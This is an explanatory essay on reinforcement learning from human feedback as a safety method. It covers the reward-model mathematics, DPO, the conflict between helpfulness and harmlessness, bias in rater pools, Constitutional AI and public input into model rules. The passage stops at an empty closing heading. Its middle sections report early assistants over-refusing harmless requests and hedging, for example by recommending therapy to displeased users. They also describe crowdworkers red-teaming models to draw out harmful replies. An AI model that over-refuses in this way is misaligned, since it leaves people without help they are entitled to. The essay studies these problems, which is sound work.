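# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety method for chat assistants, and what unrepresentative raters do to it

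## How ratings train a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to instruction following with InstructGPT in early 2022, and the method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Raters can judge how harmful an answer is as well as how useful, so developers also use RLHF as a safety method.

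Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now one stage of training among several. Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he keeps up to date, describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, some of which reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. A program cannot check in the same way whether advice is harmful, so people, or a language model standing in for them, must judge that.

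### What a pre-trained model lacks

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (parameters) so that it gives a high probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that comes next. The model can then generate text by predicting one token after another, but that text continues a document and may not answer the user. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued through topics including the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the further training that assistants get, answered in two sentences.

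A model trained only to predict web text can do worse than ramble. The web holds threats and instructions for crimes alongside good advice, and the model continues with whatever fits the text so far. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

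A user asks for help writing an angry message to a former partner, a request near the edge of what an assistant should do. A pre-trained model might continue the text with the message, or with a page of strangers' comments on the break-up. An assistant should respond more deliberately, and at least two answers are defensible. Answer A is the angry message, with a warning that the user may regret sending it. Answer B is a refusal to write the angry version, with a calmer draft instead.

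### Example answers, then comparisons

Training usually begins with imitation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to requests, and then trained GPT-3 on these answers with the same next-token method as before. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 requests. If a contractor answers the angry-message request with something like B, the model becomes a little more likely to produce replies like B.

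Imitation teaches the model the manner of an assistant, but a written example doesn't show which other replies would have been worse, or how much worse. Comparisons provide this information, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. So the developers had the fine-tuned model generate several answers to each request and asked the contractors to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 requests. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison becomes a record of the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

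Suppose that A and B come up as a pair, and that seven raters in ten prefer B.

### The reward model

A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which turns a request and an answer into a single number, the score r. Raters never supply this number. Developers infer it from the raters' choices by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

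P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to the same request. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with e ≈ 2.718, which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, P is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, P is 88%.

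The formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score on its own cannot mean "safe" or "unsafe". The formula also has no symbol for the rater. All raters share one r, so disagreement between them appears only as a small gap between two scores. If seven in ten votes favor B, the gap r(B) − r(A) is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

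To find the scores, developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In this formula, x is the request, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (w for "winner") and y_l is the one the rater rejected (l for "loser"). The logarithm is natural, and the average runs over all comparisons in the preference data. A pair adds 0.31 to the total before averaging if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. With seven votes for B and three for A, the best fit is the gap of 0.85, because a larger gap would raise the loss on the three votes for A by more than it lowered the loss on the seven for B.

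The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no rater has seen. Votes on the angry message, for example, will tend to shift the scores of an angry letter to a landlord. A modest number of raters can therefore influence a very large number of conversations.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

The assistant itself now becomes the thing to train. Reinforcement learning treats it as a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible answer y to a request x a probability π(y|x). The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests for this stage, with no new human judgements at all. The goal is to maximise

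E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score over requests from the training set and the policy's answers to them. The reference model π_ref is the starting point, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that were improbable under the reference model. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

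Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing drift: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. But Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set their penalty coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

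The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy π* takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by e raised to the power r/β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) is impractical, because there are far too many possible answers to add up, so reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and adjustment. But Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same request:

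π*(B)/π*(A) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) · exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

Suppose the starting model produces A three times as often as B. The raters' seven-to-three preference for B gives a reward gap of 0.85. If β is 1, the odds of B are multiplied by 7/3, and B's share of the two answers rises from 25% to 44%. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 7/3 to the tenth power, about 4,800, and B almost completely replaces A. Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, but they move in the same direction. With a weak penalty, a 70–30 split among raters can lead the assistant to give practically every user the majority's answer.

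Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective by training the policy directly on the preference data, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In a comparison of two answers to one request the Z(x) terms cancel again, so the policy can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes − average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]). A vote for B raises the probability of B relative to A, most strongly when the policy ranks A higher. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training, while Lambert judges that reinforcement learning is still better despite the extra work. The choice between them matters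 little for whose preferences the assistant ends up with, since DPO starts from the same votes and also assumes that one score fits everybody.

### Helpful and harmless

These formulas don't refer to safety, and the score r reflects whatever question the raters answered. If raters are asked which reply to the angry-message request is more helpful, many will pick A because it gives the user what the user wanted. If they are asked which is more harmful, many may pick A again because the former partner will have to read it. B then counts as the better answer, so the same raters have given the same two replies opposite labels.

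Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built their data collection around this split. For helpfulness, paid crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asked it for help with tasks, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

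The two sets of judgements conflicted so strongly that reward models fitted to one set alone predicted choices in the other significantly worse than chance. Some of this conflict comes from the design. When people try to extract something harmful, the more obliging reply is usually also the more harmful one, so the result does not measure how often the two aims conflict in everyday use. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models fitted to a mixture of both sets, especially the larger models, scored both kinds of conversation accurately. Assistants trained on the mixture were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than those trained for helpfulness alone.

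Training on the mixture led many of the early policies to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Such a policy would presumably have answered the angry-message request with advice to see a counsellor instead of A or B. Declining harmless requests, or answering them with excessive caution, is now called over-refusal. Bai and colleagues attribute the problem in their policies to how they had set the task. A flat "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and earns a good harmlessness score. And because the red-teaming raters always continued with the worse reply, their conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained hardly any examples of a skilful response to a bad request. The researchers had wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains what is wrong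 with a request and tries to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests during reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask raters for the best reply instead of the worst. A more representative set of raters, given the same instructions, would probably have produced the same over-cautious assistant.

Developers decide how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, whoever the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluation. They reported that their models in most cases followed instructions even when doing so could lead to real harm. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), humans still rated helpfulness, but a language model following written principles judged harmlessness.

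### Random error and bias

Raters misread answers, get tired, and waver between two replies that seem about equally good. This causes random error, which sometimes favours one reply and sometimes the other, and tends to cancel out as ratings accumulate. Bias does not cancel out, because it is a steady difference between the people who rate (the rater pool) and the people whose judgements the training is meant to reflect (the target population).

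A little algebra separates them. Let p be the share of the rater pool that prefers B, and q the share of the target population that does. If developers estimate q from n independent ratings drawn at random from the pool, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

The number of ratings, n, appears only in the second term. Suppose 70% of the pool prefer B but only 40% of the target population do, perhaps because few people in the pool have ever wanted to send such a message. The random error is typically about 14 percentage points with 10 ratings and about 1.4 with 1,000. The 30-point gap between the pool and the population is the same in both cases, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, an assistant trained on the pool's ratings chooses B over A more than 99.9% of the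 time, while one trained on the target population's ratings would do so less than 1% of the time.

InstructGPT's ratings were both noisy and unrepresentative. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. A second and third rater for each comparison would have reduced the random error and shown which requests divide people, although an agreement rate alone cannot distinguish carelessness from a real difference in values. But the contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, a group that the researchers call "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. More ratings from the same forty people would have measured their preferences more precisely without making the group more representative.

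Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, but if the same pool of raters supplied those comparisons, a model that has learned the pool's biases will pass. Bai and colleagues found that reward models fitted to helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated. For example, among pairs where the scores implied a 70% chance that one answer would be preferred, crowdworkers preferred it about 70% of the time. They concluded that users would prefer the trained assistant to earlier models at a predictable rate, provided those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

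## Deciding what written rules settle and what raters judge

Suppose everyone on a company's research team prefers B, the calmer draft, but most of its hired raters choose A, the angry message. The team could treat these ratings as mistakes, as information about what people find acceptable, or as a decision it ought to follow. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles for raters extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they intend.

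### What the ratings are for

Under extension, raters judge cases that the designers have no time to judge, and try to choose as the designers would. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with.

When designers treat ratings as evidence, a rating gives them a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

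If raters have authority, their ratings bind the designers even when the designers disagree, much as a legislature's vote binds people who opposed it. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority. A group might have it if the developer chooses members at random or to represent the public, and agrees to follow their decisions.

Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

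| What raters supply | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among raters | The majority's choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement among raters | The majority's choice is usually enough |
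| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative pool | Should the assistant be able to say this? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | By whatever rule is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

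The choice of role also determines whether an unrepresentative pool is a problem. Bias depends on the gap between p, the share of the rater pool that prefers B, and q, the share of the target population that does. Under extension, the target population is the designers. If all of them prefer B, q is 100%, and a hand-picked pool that chooses B 95% of the time serves them better than a perfect sample of a public that chooses B 40% of the time. Coyne calls concerns about representation "misplaced" under this role.

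If the ratings are evidence about a community's views, the gap between p and q is a measurement error, and the usual remedy is a representative pool of raters. If they are evidence about facts, a diverse pool matters more than a representative one. For example, a person who has received threatening messages from a former partner may recognize a threat in answer A that other raters take for venting. The pool needs such people whether or not their share of it matches their share of the population.

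Extra raters can't make up for missing knowledge. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if they judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. If 11 raters each have a 70% chance of spotting the more harmful answer, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if a blind spot lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding raters with the same blind spot makes it even less accurate.

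If raters are treated as having the authority to decide how an assistant should behave, an unrepresentative pool is illegitimate even if its ratings are wise. Crowdworkers who found the job on a freelancing site have no standing to decide for everybody else, and a company that defers to them has only moved the decision from one small group to another.

### Three sets of instructions

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT comes closest to extension. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants by comparing how they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers with the researchers' own labels. They set a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement on both tasks and made the final selection subjectively.

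The researchers first instructed raters to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected class of people, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

The written guidance for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but an answer could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" fields such as therapy or legal advice. These rules narrow what the rater has to judge, but a rater comparing the angry message with the calmer draft would still have to decide whether the angry one was only slightly more harmful, and whether advice about a break-up counts as therapy.

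Instructions to raters can also affect the assistant in ways nobody intended. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Recruiting different raters would not have changed that instruction.

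Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers had much more freedom and mostly applied their own ideas of help and harm. Bai and colleagues read samples of the workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well, because they guessed that good writers would also judge answers well. They did not screen workers for agreement with the researchers. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set of ratings. But about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection.

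On a later sample of about 320 comparisons, the Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. That figure would be worrying if the crowdworkers were meant to apply the researchers' own judgment to more comparisons, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If the researchers wanted independent evidence, the disagreement may be what they were looking for, but it does not show that the evidence was good. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

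DeepMind took a third approach with Sparrow, an assistant that can support its answers to factual questions with web search results. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies, so the researchers could train one reward model on rule violations and others on general preference.

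The researchers tested whether specific rules were worth the effort. Raters tried to make a baseline model break a specific rule in 538 conversations, and a single general rule against harmful statements in another 540. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same conversations to predict whether a conversation breaks a rule. The classifier that received the text of each rule separated violations from acceptable conversations better than the one that learned a single category of harm.

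Specific rules therefore seem to make ratings more consistent and more useful for training, but greater agreement does not show that the rules are right. Raters can agree that Sparrow gave financial advice without agreeing that it shouldn't have. DeepMind had already decided that it shouldn't, so raters of any background would have been applying DeepMind's choice.

### Mixing incompatible roles

Coyne argues that developers often combine these roles in ways that cannot work. Authority and extension are inconsistent, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing leaves no independent body to defer to. Extension and evidence also tend to conflict, because a rater can't follow both the company's view of harm and an independent standard when the two differ. An exception is a company that itself wants to track the independent standard. Evidence and authority can be combined. A jury's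 verdict, for example, carries weight both because it is likely to be right and because the court drew the jurors at random.

He finds only what he calls minor conflicts in the well-known projects, and some of his examples are stronger than others. He cites InstructGPT's test on sensitive text as a sign that OpenAI was looking for evidence, but that test measured applicants' agreement with the researchers' own labels, which is what extension requires. His better example from InstructGPT is that applicants also had to say for which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech, a question that only makes sense if they knew things the researchers did not. In Anthropic's case, he objects that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the crowdworkers' independent judgement, but Bai and colleagues, describing how they recruited workers, say its purpose was to ensure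 fair pay and hear about problems.

Coyne also complains that instructions leave raters guessing whose standard to apply. His example is a line telling InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The line comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, which define all three words at length. For borderline cases, though, the same instructions told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This supports Coyne's complaint better than the line he quotes, because it asks for the raters' own preferences, even though the researchers said they were training the model on the researchers' preferences.

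The most serious risk he describes is that a developer publicly claims to give raters one role while using them in another. A company might announce that the public decides how its assistant behaves, but choose raters who agree with it and overrule any who don't. The raters would then appear responsible for harmful answers, although the company had kept the power to decide.

Coyne proposes giving different questions to different raters. The company can set the assistant's tone. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, a sample of the community should say what is offensive, and a representative body should decide whether the assistant takes a stance on a disputed election. Anthropic's separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were a small step in this direction. The plan costs more to run, and someone must still decide how much each set of ratings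 counts when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that any method that produces a single score has to weigh the aims somehow.

### Replacing ratings of harm with written principles

Developers can also leave fewer decisions to raters by writing more rules and having a language model apply them. *Constitutional AI* did this for harmlessness in two stages.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will write the angry message on request. The researchers prompt it to criticize its answer according to a written principle, for instance by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeat this several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16. The angry message might turn into something like B. The researchers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten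 answers and the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage replaces the raters' comparisons with a language model's. The newly trained model produces two answers, A and B, to a request that invites harm. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both answers and a randomly drawn principle as a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read the probability that the feedback model gives each option. If it gives 60% to B and 20% to A, they rescale the two to add up to 100% and record 75% for B and 25% for A.

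The result works like a vote split between the two answers. If s is the share for B, the pair's loss is

− [s · log σ(r(B) − r(A)) + (1 − s) · log σ(r(A) − r(B))]

The reward model's training loss is smallest when the gap in scores, r(B) − r(A), equals ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the AI judge's probability that B is the better response. With s at 75%, the gap is about 1.1, so one AI judgement can record a degree of preference that would otherwise take several raters.

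When the researchers had the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering, it put nearly all the probability on one option, and assistants trained on those judgements gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probability s to between 40% and 60% worked better. This restriction limits the reward gap that any one comparison supports to about 0.41. Although no humans rated harm, the researchers still had to decide how strongly the model's judgements should count.

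The researchers generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than those trained on human ratings of harm, and the new assistants were almost never evasive. But the researchers had switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers and now told the workers to prefer a refusal with reasons over an evasive one, while the older assistants had learned from ratings collected without that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer idea of what a good refusal looks like, which the researchers could also have given to human raters.

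People still influenced the outcome at several points. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and the assistant that criticized and rewrote the answers had learned to be helpful from crowdworkers' ratings. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

OpenAI has used a related technique, in which a language model judges answers against written rules and those judgements feed into the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes it as needing little human data and being easy to update. When its policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and run the model again, instead of paying to replace thousands of human preference ratings that the change may have made misleading.

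Both projects had a language model judge harm, and the lower cost gives developers a strong reason to have models do more of the work. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major new trend, much cheaper than human ratings and about as good or better on benchmarks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple and Harvard, 2026) reports that people and language models now both label training data, supply rewards and evaluate finished models.

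Developers also publish general documents about how their assistants should behave. OpenAI has substantially revised its document, the Model Spec, since the first version in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company uses internally as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic's constitution was, in its early form, a list of principles that drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

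Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticize. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts a constitution that the public can read and debate with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. *Constitutional AI* argues that even if a developer releases tens of thousands of ratings, nobody can summarize their combined effect. But a company that writes its own constitution still decides alone what its assistant should value. In Coyne's terms, this is extension again, with a language model in place of the raters.

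### Asking the public about the rules

Anthropic and outside collaborators answered this objection with an experiment. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered statements from members of the public through an online interface and turned them into a constitution. They trained a model on it and evaluated the model, including its political leanings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

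In the experiment, the feedback model applies an outside group's principles rather than the designers' principles used in ordinary Constitutional AI. If that group represents the public, its principles have some claim to authority that crowdworkers' ratings lack. Representation still matters just as much, but earlier, when the group votes on the principles, because a few hundred skewed votes on a principle could affect every comparison in which the feedback model uses it.

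Two weaknesses remain. Researchers had to turn the public's statements into principles a model could apply, and their rewording could change the meaning. The process is also a kind of majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. A group that makes up 5% of a perfectly representative sample can still lose every vote, including votes on harms that fall mainly on its members.

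OpenAI asked people about an existing document, the Model Spec. In February 2025, it said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In a larger exercise in August, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and found that they largely agreed with it. It then changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80% agreement, participants from more than 50 countries, and a change to the guidelines on political content.

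If those figures are right, the average country had about 20 participants. When a country is evenly divided on a question, an estimate based on 20 people drawn at random is typically off by around 11 percentage points. The survey could detect a widespread objection to the Model Spec, but it could not show what people in most individual countries think. An overall figure of 80% also gives little indication of whether the other 20% is scattered at random or concentrated in a few groups.

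OpenAI kept the final decision. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the survey, the company turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority. That may be reasonable, as long as nobody claims that the public made the decisions.

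Collective Constitutional AI produced a trained model, so researchers could see how the public's principles affected its answers. OpenAI's survey changed the text of the Model Spec, and whether users notice the change depends on how closely later training follows the new text.

### Rules still need interpreting

No list of rules covers every case. When Sparrow's raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific harm rules covered. Glaese and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a general question about harm to discover new rules. Raters answer that question using their own sense of harm, so the results again depend on who the raters are.

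Other harms show up only across many answers. An assistant can obey a rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means an even balance and 1 means every answer reinforces the stereotype. Raters who judge one conversation at a time cannot catch this kind of bias, however well they represent the public, so somebody has to look at many answers together.

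Even when a rule clearly applies, people may read it differently. Oesterling and colleagues give three reasons why two raters might disagree about a safety rule. One may have misunderstood the task, perhaps by judging the user's request when the instructions asked about the reply. The rule may be ambiguous. A ban on offensive language, for example, leaves open whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Or the raters may understand the rule equally well but hold different views about harm. Better training for raters addresses misunderstanding and clearer wording addresses ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

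In practice the last two are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that an assistant should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any attempt to make this precise would favour some people's understanding of equality over others'. A developer who clarifies the wording is deciding a moral question, but may believe the change is only technical.

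The researchers built a tool for finding such differences without asking raters to explain themselves. They listed 483 things a text might contain, such as a mention of ammunition, and had a language model mark which ones appeared in each text. For each rater, they fitted a simple formula that uses those marks to predict whether the rater will label a text "unsafe". The formula treats a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm. If one rater's formula gives heavy weight to any mention of drugs and another's doesn't, the two raters were applying different rules under the same instructions. The formulas predicted more than 80% of the labels given by language models. When fitted to ratings from people, they also showed systematic differences between demographic groups in what they treated as unsafe.

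The researchers tested the method on language models first because models, too, often give different answers about whether a response is safe. Coyne suggests that a feedback model learns what "ethical" or "polite" means from its pre-training text. The people who wrote that text are another unrepresentative pool, and no developer recruited them or showed them the rule.

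## Recruiting the raters

Unlike the people whose writing ends up in pre-training data, raters apply for the job, and somebody decides how to find them. Suppose a developer wants the judgements of all adults in one country and advertises the work on a freelancing site. Only people who use the site will see the advert. Some of them ignore it because of the pay or because they don't want to read abuse all day. The developer turns away some applicants. Of the people who start, a few rate thousands of answers and others stop after an afternoon.

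### How a pool drifts from its population

These losses do no harm if the people who drop out would have rated as the others do. A pool made up mostly of men gives an unbiased result on any question where men and women agree. Bias arises when the chance of getting through a stage depends on the judgement itself, or on something that goes with it, and it can build up from stage to stage. Let q again be the share of the target population that prefers answer B, the calmer draft, and let p now be the share of all ratings that favour B. Then

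p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × k₄

Each k is a ratio comparing people who prefer B with people who prefer A. The first, k₁, compares their chances of seeing the advert, k₂ their chances of applying once they have seen it, and k₃ their chances of passing the screening. The last, k₄, compares the average number of ratings each person then supplies.

Suppose that 40% of the population prefers B. Of the people who prefer B, 55% see the advert, compared with 40% of the others. The same percentages of each group then apply after seeing the advert, and pass the screening after applying. Raters who prefer B supply 55 ratings each, compared with 40 from each of the others. The ratio at each of these four stages is 1.375, and the product of the ratios is about 3.6, so about 70% of the ratings favour B. This is the same 30-point gap as in the earlier example, but each stage produced only a small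 part of it. The ratios can also offset one another, so a pool that is skewed at one stage may still produce representative ratings.

Google's work on LaMDA, a family of dialogue models, went through all of these stages. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how some people held conversations with a model and others then judged whether its replies broke any of a list of safety rules. The researchers used the judgements to train a filter for unsafe replies, without reinforcement learning. They recruited raters only in the United States and ran the conversations in English.

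People also decline to rate material that may upset them. Google warned participants that the chatbot had no safety filters and might produce inappropriate replies, and told them they could end the session if this made them uncomfortable. Glaese and colleagues report that DeepMind let Sparrow's raters skip any task or rule to protect their well-being, without losing pay or standing. Both policies are decent, and developers should not drop them to get more representative data. But they probably mean that the people most upset by threats rate the fewest of them, which leaves more of that work to people who are less bothered by them. The size of the effect would depend on how many raters opt out.

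Screening can remove raters who misunderstand the task, but it can also remove raters who disagree with the researchers. DeepMind gave its raters a click-through tutorial and comprehension checks, which should mostly catch people who misunderstood the task. OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's contractors agreed with the researchers, which would also have caught people who understood the task but saw harm differently. Google's procedure fell between the two. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning each judged 100 conversations, and the team checked the crowdworkers' quality against their answers. A crowdworker who disagreed with the specialists may have been careless, or may have understood an insult better than they did.

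The last ratio is easy to forget because surveys of raters usually count each rater once, however much data they supplied. In a survey of everyone who had ever worked on Anthropic's 2022 project, the raters could match the country's population perfectly, and the results could still reveal little about the twenty or so crowdworkers who at one point had supplied most of the data.

### Whose judgements the pool should match

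How unrepresentative a pool of raters is depends on which population it should match, and more than one choice is defensible. Suppose that half of adults under 35 prefer B, and 80% of older adults do. A pool in which 60% of raters are under 35 will prefer B 62% of the time. If the target population is the assistant's users, and 60% of them are also under 35, that figure is correct. If the target is all adults, of whom perhaps 30% are under 35, the correct figure is 71%, and the pool's is nine points too low. If the target is people who have received threatening messages from a former partner, 90% may prefer B, and even a pool with nobody under 35 would reach only 80%.

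The percentages are invented, but developers do face this choice. Thoppilan and colleagues compared their raters with LaMDA's users and concluded that the pool "may not be fully reflective of the user base". They hoped in future to select crowdworkers who mirror the system's target users. They also call for involving "relevant communities" in data collection, because cultures differ in what they regard as safe. This is a different target from matching the user base. Glaese and colleagues point out that underrepresented groups are the most likely to be at risk of harm from dialogue systems. They wanted both users and affected groups to have a say in the rules.

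Recruiting raters to match the users, which seems the natural default for a commercial product, has two problems. The first is that users have selected themselves too. If an assistant suits young professionals, more of them will use it, and a rater pool that mirrors the users will keep the assistant suited to them. People who tried it, found it offensive and left are no longer among the users being matched. The second is that the assistant can also harm people who don't use it. In the angry-message example, the former partner receives the message but may never have opened the assistant.

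If 3% of adults have a relevant experience, a representative pool of 100 raters will contain about three people who do. A developer who wants more of their judgements has to recruit them deliberately, and would then be wrong to use the same pool to decide how cautious the assistant should be about recipes or tax forms.

### What the published figures describe

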